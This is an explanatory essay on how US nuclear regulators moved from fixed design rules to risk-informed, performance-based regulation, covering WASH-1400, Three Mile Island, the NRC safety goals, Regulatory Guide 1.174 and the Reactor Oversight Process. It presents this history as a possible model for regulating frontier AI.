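# The US Nuclear Regulator's Move to Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Rules as a Model for Frontier AI

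## Fixed design rules and the first reactor risk study, 1956–1979

US nuclear regulators began with fixed engineering rules and, over about fifty years, added estimates of accident probability while keeping those rules. Some researchers cite this history when they propose rules for frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones) because they want a similar combination of numerical risk limits and specific required safeguards.

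The first regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power. It issued its first reactor licensing rules in 1956. Congress later broke up the AEC, and a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over its licensing work in January 1975.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core. Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel afterwards, and without cooling water the fuel melts. A very large release of radioactivity can happen only if the fuel melts. Most of reactor safety therefore consists of keeping water on the core and, if that fails, keeping the radioactivity inside the building.

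### Licensing by listed accidents

The AEC had no accident record from which to work out how often cooling would fail. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, sums up what it relied on instead as three D's: design-basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth. (Wellock is the NRC's historian and also wrote the book *Safe Enough?*.)

A design-basis accident is one that the rules require a plant's safety systems to handle. The most demanding was a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. To get a licence, a company had to show by calculation that emergency pumps would refill the reactor in time and that the containment, the thick steel and concrete structure around the reactor, would hold the steam. It did not have to estimate how likely such a break was.

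The calculation used deliberately unfavourable assumptions, such as the plant losing outside power at the same moment. The safety margin is the gap between the calculated conditions and those at which equipment would actually fail. Designers also had to assume that one component failed when the plant needed it, and to choose the component whose failure would do the most harm. Under this single-failure rule, no single failure may disable a safety function, which in practice meant a backup for nearly every pump, valve and generator on which safety depended.

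Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure causes a release of radioactive material. The metal tubes around the fuel are one layer, the steel reactor vessel is another, and the containment is a third. Emergency cooling and distance from cities provide further protection.

In 1966, reviewers of two large new plants realised that a melted core might burn through the vessel and breach the containment, a scenario engineers jokingly named the China syndrome. Until then the AEC had counted on the containment to hold even if everything else failed. Now it had to argue that emergency cooling was reliable enough to prevent a melt. As Wellock recounts, a 1965 draft of the AEC's general design criteria had about two dozen items and applied the single-failure rule to reactor protection systems and control rod malfunctions. The 1967 draft had 70 items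 and extended the rule to electric power, decay-heat removal, and the cooling of core and containment. The rules were still deterministic in form, but they now depended on an unstated judgement about probability.

Five terms recur in the later history. The examples here all concern backup power, to make them easier to compare.

- A *deterministic* requirement obliges a plant to withstand a listed accident, or to contain a listed feature, however likely the accident is. Example: the plant must be able to cool its core after losing both the grid and one diesel generator.
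- A *prescriptive* rule sets the means. Example: the plant must have two diesel generators of a stated size, in separate rooms, and must test each one monthly.
- A *performance-based* rule sets a measurable result and leaves the means to the operator. Example: the diesels must start on at least 95 of every 100 attempts, and the operator decides how to maintain them.
- A *risk-informed* decision uses risk estimates alongside deterministic requirements and engineering judgement. Example: an operator asks to keep one diesel out of service for 14 days instead of 3. The regulator looks at the estimated added risk, but may still demand a temporary generator because the remaining diesel would have no backup.
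- A *risk-based* decision follows the estimate alone. Example: the regulator grants the same request because the added risk falls below a limit, and considers nothing else.

More than one of these five terms can apply to the same rule. For example, a rule that fuel must stay below a set temperature after the largest pipe break is deterministic because it specifies the accident, and performance-based because it leaves the choice of equipment open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its own mixture of calculated probabilities and engineering judgement "risk-informed, performance-based regulation".

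### Early attempts at a probability

The AEC did want to quantify the risk of accidents. In 1950 its reactor safety committee said it would no longer be concerned if the probability of a reactor disaster were shown to be one in a million, but nobody could show this. In 1957 WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study, estimated that a worst-case accident in which cooling and containment both failed would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. After polling experts, the AEC called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low" but admitted that no one knew what it was.

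A 1965 update, which considered larger reactors, raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. One contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Regulatory staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

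A dispute over emergency shutdown exposed the weak point in such figures. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands. He allowed for a single cause disabling several redundant parts at once, as had happened at a West German reactor where one manufacturing defect disabled the shutdown relays. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of an accident involving such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called that figure "nonsense". During this debate AEC staff wrote down an informal target of one in a million for a major accident and one in ten million for any one scenario. It would have taken generations of operating experience to check whether reactors met either target.

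By Wellock's account, political pressure forced the AEC to take the next step. A senator had asked for the unpublished update, a court had ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence that the worst accidents were rare enough to disregard. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate accident probabilities and consequences together. Some of its leaders hoped his work would supersede WASH-740. In May 1973, when little of the detailed analysis was done, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences, and they told him to go ahead.

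The finished work was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method that lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. It has four steps.

1. Analysts list the *initiating events* that could start an accident, such as a pipe break or the loss of grid power, and estimate how often each happens per year.
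2. For each one they draw an *event tree*, which branches forward in time. Emergency cooling works or fails; then the containment holds or fails. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence, and its frequency is that of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of every branch along the way.
3. To get the branch probabilities they draw *fault trees*, which run backward from a failure to its causes. If either of two faults is enough, an OR gate joins them and the probabilities roughly add. If both must occur, an AND gate joins them and the probabilities multiply, provided the faults are independent. The analysts keep going down until they reach things with a failure record, such as pumps, valves and human mistakes.
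4. For the sequences that melt the core, they estimate how much radioactivity escapes, and combine this with weather and population data to get deaths, illness and property damage.

WASH-1400 contains a small fault tree for the loss of electric power to a reactor's safety systems. These systems need alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current to control them, so losing either one disables them. If each supply fails with probability 0.001, the probability of losing at least one is about 0.002. Alternating current is lost only if the grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail.

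An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, takes that last branch further. Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.1 times a year, each of its two backup diesels fails with probability 0.05, and the crew fails to restore power before the core overheats with probability 0.1. If the diesels fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000025,

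or 2.5 in 100,000 per year. Adding up all such sequences gives the plant's *core damage frequency*, the estimated number of accidents that damage the core, per reactor per year.

Now suppose that 5% of diesel failures have a shared cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake. The probability that a shared cause disables both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The probability that both fail independently is 0.0475 × 0.0475, or about 0.0023. The total is about 0.0048, compared with 0.0025 in the first calculation, so this seemingly minor assumption nearly doubles the frequency of the sequence, to 4.8 in 100,000 per year.

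Shared causes also change how much another backup helps. The table adds a third diesel, assuming the shared cause disables all three.

| Core damage per 100,000 years (illustrative) | Two diesels | Three diesels |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| 5% of failures share a cause | 4.8 | 2.6 |

The third machine cuts the calculated risk twentyfold if the shared cause is ignored, but by less than half if it is included. This is largely why engineers who distrusted the early estimates preferred different kinds of safeguards to more copies of the same one.

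### The Rasmussen report

The study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. It examined two plants in detail, Surry 1, a pressurised-water reactor in Virginia, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team chose them because they were the largest of each type about to start up, then extended the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

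The team had planned to rely mainly on fault trees, which Bell Labs devised in 1962 for the US missile programme. Fault trees suited single systems but were poor at representing how a reactor's safety systems depend on one another, so the team added event trees to define the accident sequences. Wellock regards combining the two as the study's key innovation. Failure data came mostly from other industries, and many of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The team used a computer to carry those uncertainties through the calculations, repeatedly drawing random values from each range. Only two systems had enough operating history to check the predictions, which matched the record to within about a factor of two.

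The team's main finding was that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years, which for 100 reactors means a chance of one in 200 each year. The per-reactor rate was about fifty times the one in a million that people at the AEC had usually quoted. The team also concluded that most melts would do little harm outside the plant, with the most likely one causing less than one death and under $1 million in off-site damage. It estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor-year.

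More useful, in retrospect, was the ranking of causes. At the pressurised-water plant the team estimated:

| Size of break in the cooling system | Breaks per reactor-year | Resulting core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | about 3 in a million |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | about 6 in a million |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | about 20 in a million |

The large break, around which the AEC had built its licensing, contributed about a seventh as much as the smallest breaks. Small breaks were ten times as frequent, and the high-pressure pumps needed to cope with them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps used for large ones. Transients, disturbances such as a loss of grid power that require the reactor to shut down, also mattered, as did human error. After a large break, for example, operators had to realign the cooling system by hand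 once the first supply of water had gone in, and human error accounted for most of the chance that this step would fail.

One finding led directly to a repair. At Surry, two valves in a row separated the reactor's high-pressure water from a cooling system built for about a quarter of that pressure. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice, and if the second then broke, the water would burst the weaker system and open a path around the containment. This sequence was the main contributor to the larger releases. The team calculated that testing each valve monthly would make it about 20 times less likely. The deterministic rules had not revealed the problem, and the remedy did not depend on the overall risk figure being right.

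Public argument centred on the Executive Summary's comparison of reactor accidents with everyday risks. It gave a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for motor vehicles, and rated a reactor accident as no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteorite, and no less. The comparison had two problems. It set death rates for cars and aircraft, which come from counting, beside a reactor figure that came from a long chain of estimates. Its graphs also counted only deaths soon after an accident, though a table further on showed that a one-in-a-million accident might also cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. According to Wellock, James Ramey, an AEC commissioner drawn to the study's public relations value, had added the comparison to the plan.

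### The Lewis review and the NRC's 1979 statement

The NRC commissioned an outside review of the study in 1977 in response to complaints from Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the agency. The physicist Harold Lewis led a group of seven that included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five. The group thought that factor was too small but declined to suggest another.

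Their sharpest criticism concerned shared causes. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to go in, Rasmussen's team started from two extremes. If rods fail independently, at one in 10,000 each, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred also causes the other two rods to fail, the chance is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, and got one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower extreme was already absurd, and an ordinary average of the two numbers would have been several hundred times higher. The practical effect was probably smaller than that gap suggests. NRC staff later used operating experience to estimate how likely the whole shutdown system was to fail, and their result suggested a probability four or five times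 the study's.

The study's other faults biased its risk estimate in both directions. It ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as a crew had done during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this made the estimate too high. But the reviewers were unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. The team had also applied results from two plants to a hundred without widening the uncertainty range, although many reactors lacked a pump trip that had cut one calculated melt probability at Peach Bottom tenfold. In addition, no event tree can be proved complete. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

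There was too little operating experience to test the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, in which that rate would produce an average of 0.015 melts. A rate fifty times higher would produce an average of 0.75, and would still leave an almost even chance of seeing none. Lewis was asked on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were. He answered, "That's exactly right." EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, was more confident. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of less than four at most, and had more likely overstated it.

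The reviewers thought the method's strength was comparing one accident sequence with another. They complained that the NRC had not acted on the findings it already had, and that neither its research nor its regulatory priorities adequately reflected the importance of transients, small leaks and human error. They said absolute probabilities needed good data and should not be used uncritically to settle policy. They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it, and said the Executive Summary described the report's contents poorly.

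The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979, in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress. The Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). This was narrower than the repudiation of WASH-1400 that people sometimes describe, and the same statement supported "extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, with the criticisms in view, but could not make those numbers the principal basis of any regulatory decision. Ten weeks later, a stuck valve caused a small leak at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators misread the situation and made it worse, melting part of the core.

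## How risk estimates entered nuclear regulation, 1979–1998

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps stopped feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The plant had equipment to handle the loss of this water supply, but several other things also went wrong.

1. The reactor shut down within seconds, as it should have. Backup feedwater pumps started, but valves on their lines stood closed after earlier testing, and no water got through for eight minutes.
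2. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. It then stuck open, and the system lost water through it as it would through a small broken pipe.
3. A control-room light went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.
4. High-pressure pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw a rising level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, concluded that there was too much water, and cut the flow.
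5. More than two hours into the accident, someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

The containment held, and the release outside the plant was small. Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of the same make, had misread the same kind of stuck valve in 1977 but caught the mistake in time.

WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks, transients and human error above the large pipe break, and the Three Mile Island accident combined all three. The accident also went beyond the single-failure rule, since the closed valves, the stuck valve and the operators' mistake were separate failures. WASH-1400 had not predicted this exact sequence, and neither of the two plants it studied was the same make as Three Mile Island. The study's overall figure implied only about a 1.5% chance of a melt by then, so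 the accident did not support it. The true rate was probably higher, though nobody could tell from one accident how much higher.

Two inquiries followed, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny and an NRC special group led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. Both recommended wider use of PRA alongside the traditional methods, according to the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). Until then the agency had used probabilities in only a few parts of licensing, such as estimating the chance that an aircraft or a tornado would hit a site. Both inquiries also recommended that the NRC explain how safe it thought a reactor should be.

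### The first uses after the accident

The Zion plant, north of Chicago, and the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, received early attention because so many people lived nearby. Their owners commissioned full risk studies, completed in 1981 and 1982, that included fires, earthquakes and high winds. The analysts found that these hazards could matter as much as failures of the plants' own equipment. This supported the Lewis group, which had doubted WASH-1400's conclusion that such hazards added little to the risk.

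The NRC also used PRA in writing two new rules, and in both cases the estimates led to a new deterministic requirement. A 1984 rule covered transients in which the control rods fail to enter the core, the subject of Epler's dispute with General Electric. It required owners to install specified equipment independent of the existing shutdown system. A 1988 rule covered station blackout, the loss of both the grid and the backup generators. It required each plant to be able to cool its core without either for a set time, which depended partly on how reliable the plant's power supplies were.

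### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC still had not officially defined how safe was safe enough. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, traces its safety goals to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's panel of outside experts. The committee asked for numerical goals in May 1979 and drafted a trial set in 1980. Its draft gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so 1,000 deaths in one accident counted as about 4,000. The NRC published its own draft in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final statement in August 1986.

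The final statement has two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

Two numerical health objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Many industry commenters had asked for 1%.

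The yearly risks follow from US death rates:

| | Background risk per year | 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental death | about 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Death from cancer | about 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |

The 1983 version had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Most of those people live too far away to receive much radiation, so the average would have hidden the risk to those who live close. The smaller radius corrected this. But both objectives still concern the average individual, as the advisory committee pointed out about the cancer objective in 1985, and do not depend on how many people are exposed. A plant near a city can therefore have the same score as one in farmland, even though an accident near the city would kill many more people. The goals also omit the committee's extra weight for large accidents and set no limit on land contamination, which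 NRC staff in 1997 called a potentially major effect of a severe accident, citing Chernobyl.

The NRC used the safety goals to judge its own rules and did not make them conditions of a licence. During the trial period, it barred parties from litigating the goals in its hearings. The 1986 policy statement, which a later NRC staff paper described as "not a regulation", allowed staff to consider the goals as one factor in a licensing decision, but never as the sole basis. The goals did not exempt any plant from regulations. In 1990 the Commission ruled that probabilistic risk assessments were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards, even though the plants it had sampled appeared to do better than the health objectives required.

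The goals exclude sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the Commission saw no basis for measuring their risk. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from records of similar pumps, but past attacks are a poor guide to the next one because an attacker chooses when and where to strike, may disable several backups on purpose, and can change plans when defences change. The NRC covered these threats with deterministic security rules instead. Thirty-five years later, Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) were still working on how to extend risk methods to security in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*.

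### Five plants in depth, then every plant

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990) was the most thorough study of the period. It reanalyzed Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants studied in WASH-1400, and added Zion, Sequoyah in Tennessee and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The five plants had different types of containment, which mattered because the physics of a melted core inside a containment was the least understood part of the calculation.

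Where data were lacking, for example on whether burning hydrogen would breach a containment, the team consulted panels of specialists. Each specialist gave a probability distribution instead of a single value. As in WASH-1400, a computer drew repeatedly from the distributions, here producing a range of results with a mean. This was a serious answer to the Lewis group's complaint that error bounds were understated, though the ranges were only as good as the specialists' judgment of their own uncertainty.

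For accidents that start with failures inside the plant, the mean yearly risks to an average person nearby were well below the health objectives:

| | Objective | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 100 million | 5 in 100 billion |
| Fatal cancer | 2 in a million | 2 in a billion | 4 in 10 billion |

Surry's margin on early death was about 25-fold, and the other three margins were a thousandfold or more, so a tenfold error would not have changed any of the results. But these figures leave out fires and earthquakes.

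In November 1988, the NRC asked every plant owner to examine its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It did not require a probabilistic risk assessment, but most owners chose to do one, and most had finished by 1995. The NRC treated the examinations as a search for problems, not a test that a plant had to pass. Under the NRC policy behind the programme, plants still under construction did not need such a review to establish adequate safety.

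The quality of these studies varied. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC's oversight, compared Sequoyah with Watts Bar, which had the same design and owner. The first estimate of accident likelihood was about 13 times higher for Watts Bar than for Sequoyah, but after some recalculation the ratio fell to two. A real difference between the plants might explain part of the original gap, but an estimate that changes this much when recalculated is a weak basis for relaxing a rule. In April 1995 the NRC concluded that the examinations were not a complete basis for risk-based regulatory decisions, and urged the industry to standardise its methods.

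### Core damage and early release as stand-ins

A health objective is hard to apply to a particular plant because it requires a complete PRA, from the core melt through to the weather and the evacuation, and each step adds uncertainty. The NRC therefore looked for measures it could calculate at an earlier step.

The 1983 trial goals included a limit on core damage frequency of one large core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The Commission dropped the limit from its final statement, but in 1990 it called the same figure a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules aimed at preventing accidents. At that rate, 100 reactors would average one such accident per century.

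The NRC took longer to settle on a measure for radioactive releases. The 1986 statement proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define "large". Staff worked on a definition for years, then found that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million limit, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The Commission let them stop in June 1993. Two years later EPRI introduced *large early release frequency*, the estimated yearly frequency of a large release that happens before people nearby can be protected, for example by evacuation. NRC staff adopted the measure with a guideline of one in 100,000 reactor-years.

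The link between these stand-ins and the health objectives is a matter of division. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, the objective for early deaths (5 in 10 million per year) holds as long as the average person within a mile has less than a 5% chance of dying when it does:

0.0000005 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.05.

Core damage frequency stands in for the cancer objective in the same way. At one core damage accident per 10,000 years, the objective is met if such an accident gives the average person within 10 miles less than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer. NRC staff judged from existing risk studies that the release guideline was about right for the early-death objective. The stand-ins are convenient but leave out information. In particular, large early release frequency excludes releases that come late enough for people to evacuate, however much land they contaminate.

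### The 1995 policy statement

By the mid-1990s different NRC offices were using PRA inconsistently, and the agency was short of people who understood it. The Commission's policy statement of August 1995 made four commitments:

1. The NRC would increase its use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, and in a way that complemented the deterministic approach and supported defence in depth.
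2. It would use PRA to reduce unnecessary conservatism in its requirements and, where appropriate, to support new ones. Existing rules would stay in force until the NRC revised them.
3. Risk estimates would be as realistic as practicable, and the supporting data should be open to public review.
4. The NRC would apply the safety goals, with due regard for uncertainty, when deciding whether to impose new general requirements on existing plants.

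The second commitment drew objections. One commenter thought the draft favoured deregulation, and another feared an extra layer of regulation. The NRC replied that it did not intend to replace defence in depth with PRA. The first worry had some basis, since the NRC could generally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the safety gain was substantial and justified the cost, unless the plant needed the requirement for adequate protection. PRA could help a proposed requirement pass that test, but it could also show that an old requirement contributed little to safety.

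The Commission recognised that the deterministic approach already relied on judgements about probability. Designers did not have to plan for a rupture of the reactor vessel, for instance, because regulators had judged it too improbable. The Commission saw PRA as a way to make such judgements explicit and to cover combinations of failures that the single-failure rule missed. It also acknowledged that the methods were still weak on *errors of commission*, in which people do something harmful rather than fail to act, and on the influence of management. The operators at Three Mile Island had made such an error when they cut the flow of water. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2021) noted that the agency had not revised the statement since publishing it.

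### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC set out a procedure for applying the policy in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), better known by its number, Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide covers requests by plant owners to change their *licensing basis*, the body of requirements and commitments under which a plant operates. For example, an owner might want to test a pump less often or keep a generator out of service for longer. Use of the guide is voluntary. The accompanying notice, *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), presents it as an acceptable method when an owner chooses to support a request with risk information.

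A proposed change should satisfy five principles:

1. It meets current regulations, unless the owner is openly asking for an exemption or a rule change.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in core damage frequency or risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects afterwards.

Only the fourth principle has numerical limits. There is one set for core damage and another for large early releases, and a change has to satisfy both. All figures are per reactor-year.

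| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 in a million | 1 to 10 in 10 million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early release |
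| Above 10 in a million | Above 10 in 10 million | Does not normally consider it |

If there are signs that a plant's total is well above those levels, the NRC may not approve even a very small increase, and the owner may have to explain why it should not reduce the risk instead. The guide also tells staff to track the cumulative effect of changes. Otherwise an owner could make twenty changes that each raised the core damage frequency by 0.9 in a million, for a total increase of 18 in a million, which the NRC would not normally consider as a single request. An owner who bundles several changes may not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a leaking steam generator tube, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

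The NRC staff called the limits approximate and compared them with mean estimates. They distinguished three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns inputs such as a valve's failure rate, and analysts can carry it through the calculation. Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree about how to represent something such as human performance, and the owner should test whether a reasonable alternative would change the answer. Completeness uncertainty comes from what the analysis omits, and its size is hard or impossible to estimate. This third kind is the strongest reason for keeping defence in depth as a separate principle, since a layer of protection may work against an accident that nobody has modelled.

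The NRC staff acknowledged that they could have let plant owners drop any measure not needed for adequate protection, unless it substantially reduced risk at a justified cost. They instead allowed only small increases in risk, because the risk estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing even in a mature industry.

### A change that passes on the numbers and fails

Suppose an owner wants to retire its containment sprays. After an accident, these cool the air inside the containment and wash radioactive particles out of it. At this invented plant they play no part in cooling the core, and nothing else can cool the containment after a melt. The owner has requested the necessary exemption from the design rules. The plant's core damage frequency is 4 in 100,000 per year, and its analysts estimate what would happen in 1,000 core melts:

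| Outcome of 1,000 core melts (illustrative) | With sprays | Without sprays |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails early, with a large release | 50 | 52 |
| Containment fails late | 100 | 548 |
| Containment holds | 850 | 400 |

Core damage frequency does not change. The increase in large early release frequency is

0.00004 × 2/1,000 = 0.00000008,

or 0.8 in 10 million per year, which is below the limit for a very small increase. The plant's total is about 2 in a million, well within the guideline of 10 in a million. On the fourth principle alone, the sprays could go.

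Without the sprays, however, the containment would hold in 400 of 1,000 melts instead of 850. Nearly all the additional failures come late, after people have had time to leave, so they do not count towards large early release frequency. The change still fails the second principle, because the 1998 guide calls for a reasonable balance among preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences, and this owner would be relying almost entirely on the first and third. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a revision of the guide, specifies that a change should not significantly affect the containment function or the equipment that supports it, and gives sprays as an example. It adds that risk results should not be the only basis for concluding that the layers remain in balance.

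The owner might offer to have workers connect a portable pump during an accident, but that would conflict with another of the guide's tests, which is that owners should not rely too heavily on procedures to make up for missing equipment. A permanently installed cooling system that did the same job would have a better chance of passing, because the guide allows owners to change how they achieve defence in depth.

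Most requests are less clear-cut than this one. The guide sets no number for a "reasonable balance", so two competent reviewers could disagree about a plant whose containment would hold in 750 melts instead of 850. The Commission told staff in 2011, and again in 2016, to make the wording on defence in depth more precise. The NRC revision explains each test at much greater length but still leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as a significant reduction.

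## Oversight by measured performance and later tests of the approach, 2000–2026

Regulatory Guide 1.174 applied risk estimates to changes that plant owners requested. In April 2000, the NRC began using risk estimates in its routine supervision of operating plants as well, through the Reactor Oversight Process. Previously, NRC staff had graded each plant about every two years. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations (King, 2026), reports that critics had found those grades inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque.

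Bad grades also had weak consequences. They could put a plant on the NRC's Watch List, but the Union of Concerned Scientists noted in its essay *Reactor Oversight Process* that the old system provided for little beyond observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois stayed on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years. Fines often came long after a violation and were much smaller than the cost of the repair.

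### Indicators, inspections and colours

NRC's *ROP Framework* bases the new process on performance indicators and inspections. Every quarter, owners report indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, the reliability of emergency power and the amount of coolant leaking from the reactor. NRC inspectors cover what the indicators miss, check the owners' figures, and review how well each owner finds and fixes its own problems. Every site gets this baseline inspection, which in 2000 took about 2,165 hours a year.

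The NRC gives each indicator and each inspection finding a colour. For findings that affect the reactor, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the estimated risk, per reactor-year:

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million | 1 to 10 in 10 million |
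| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million | 10 to 100 in 10 million |
| Red | Above 100 in a million | Above 100 in 10 million |

The NRC set the top of the white band to match Regulatory Guide 1.174, so a yellow or red finding means that a fault added more risk than the agency would normally accept from a planned change. Not every colour comes from a risk calculation. Some indicators have no yellow or red level because the NRC could not tie them directly to risk, and security findings have used deterministic thresholds.

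A table called the action matrix then turns the colours into a response. Its five columns run from routine oversight to a shutdown, and Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), a compilation by an anti-nuclear group, tracks every US reactor through them. In simplified form:

| Column | Typical trigger | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | One white result | Follow-up inspection by the regional office |
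| 3 | One yellow result | Broader regional inspection |
| 4 | One red result, or repeated serious problems | Headquarters steps in, with a major inspection and possible orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable overall performance | The plant may not operate |

To follow one finding through the process, take again the invented plant with two backup diesels, which loses grid power 0.1 times a year.

1. An inspector reads the maintenance records and discovers that mechanics had reassembled a fuel valve wrongly. One diesel could not have started for seven days.
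2. The inspector runs through a set of screening questions. The fault disabled a safety system, so the inspector cannot simply call it green and passes it to the NRC's risk analysts.
3. With both diesels in service, this sequence damages the core 0.000025 times a year. With one diesel certain to fail, the figure is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005. The difference applied for seven days of the year, so the increase is 0.000475 × 7/365, or about 9 in a million. The finding is white.
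4. The owner can dispute the assumptions, for example by arguing that the crew could have repaired the valve in time.
5. If the colour stands, the NRC issues a notice of violation and the plant moves to column 2. The owner must reply with a plan to correct the fault and prevent a repeat, and inspectors check the work later. There is normally no fine.

If the same mistake had gone unnoticed for 30 days, the increase would have been 39 in a million, making the finding yellow. The colour therefore measures the risk a mistake added, which can depend on luck as well as carelessness.

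Most findings stop at the second step. In one inspection at Davis-Besse, for instance, the NRC noted that a maintenance problem had not made safety systems more likely to be unavailable and was unrelated to fire or flood. It recorded a "non-cited violation", meaning that the owner had to fix the problem but faced no formal enforcement.

### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

Davis-Besse was also where the new approach had its first serious failure. The fullest account is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

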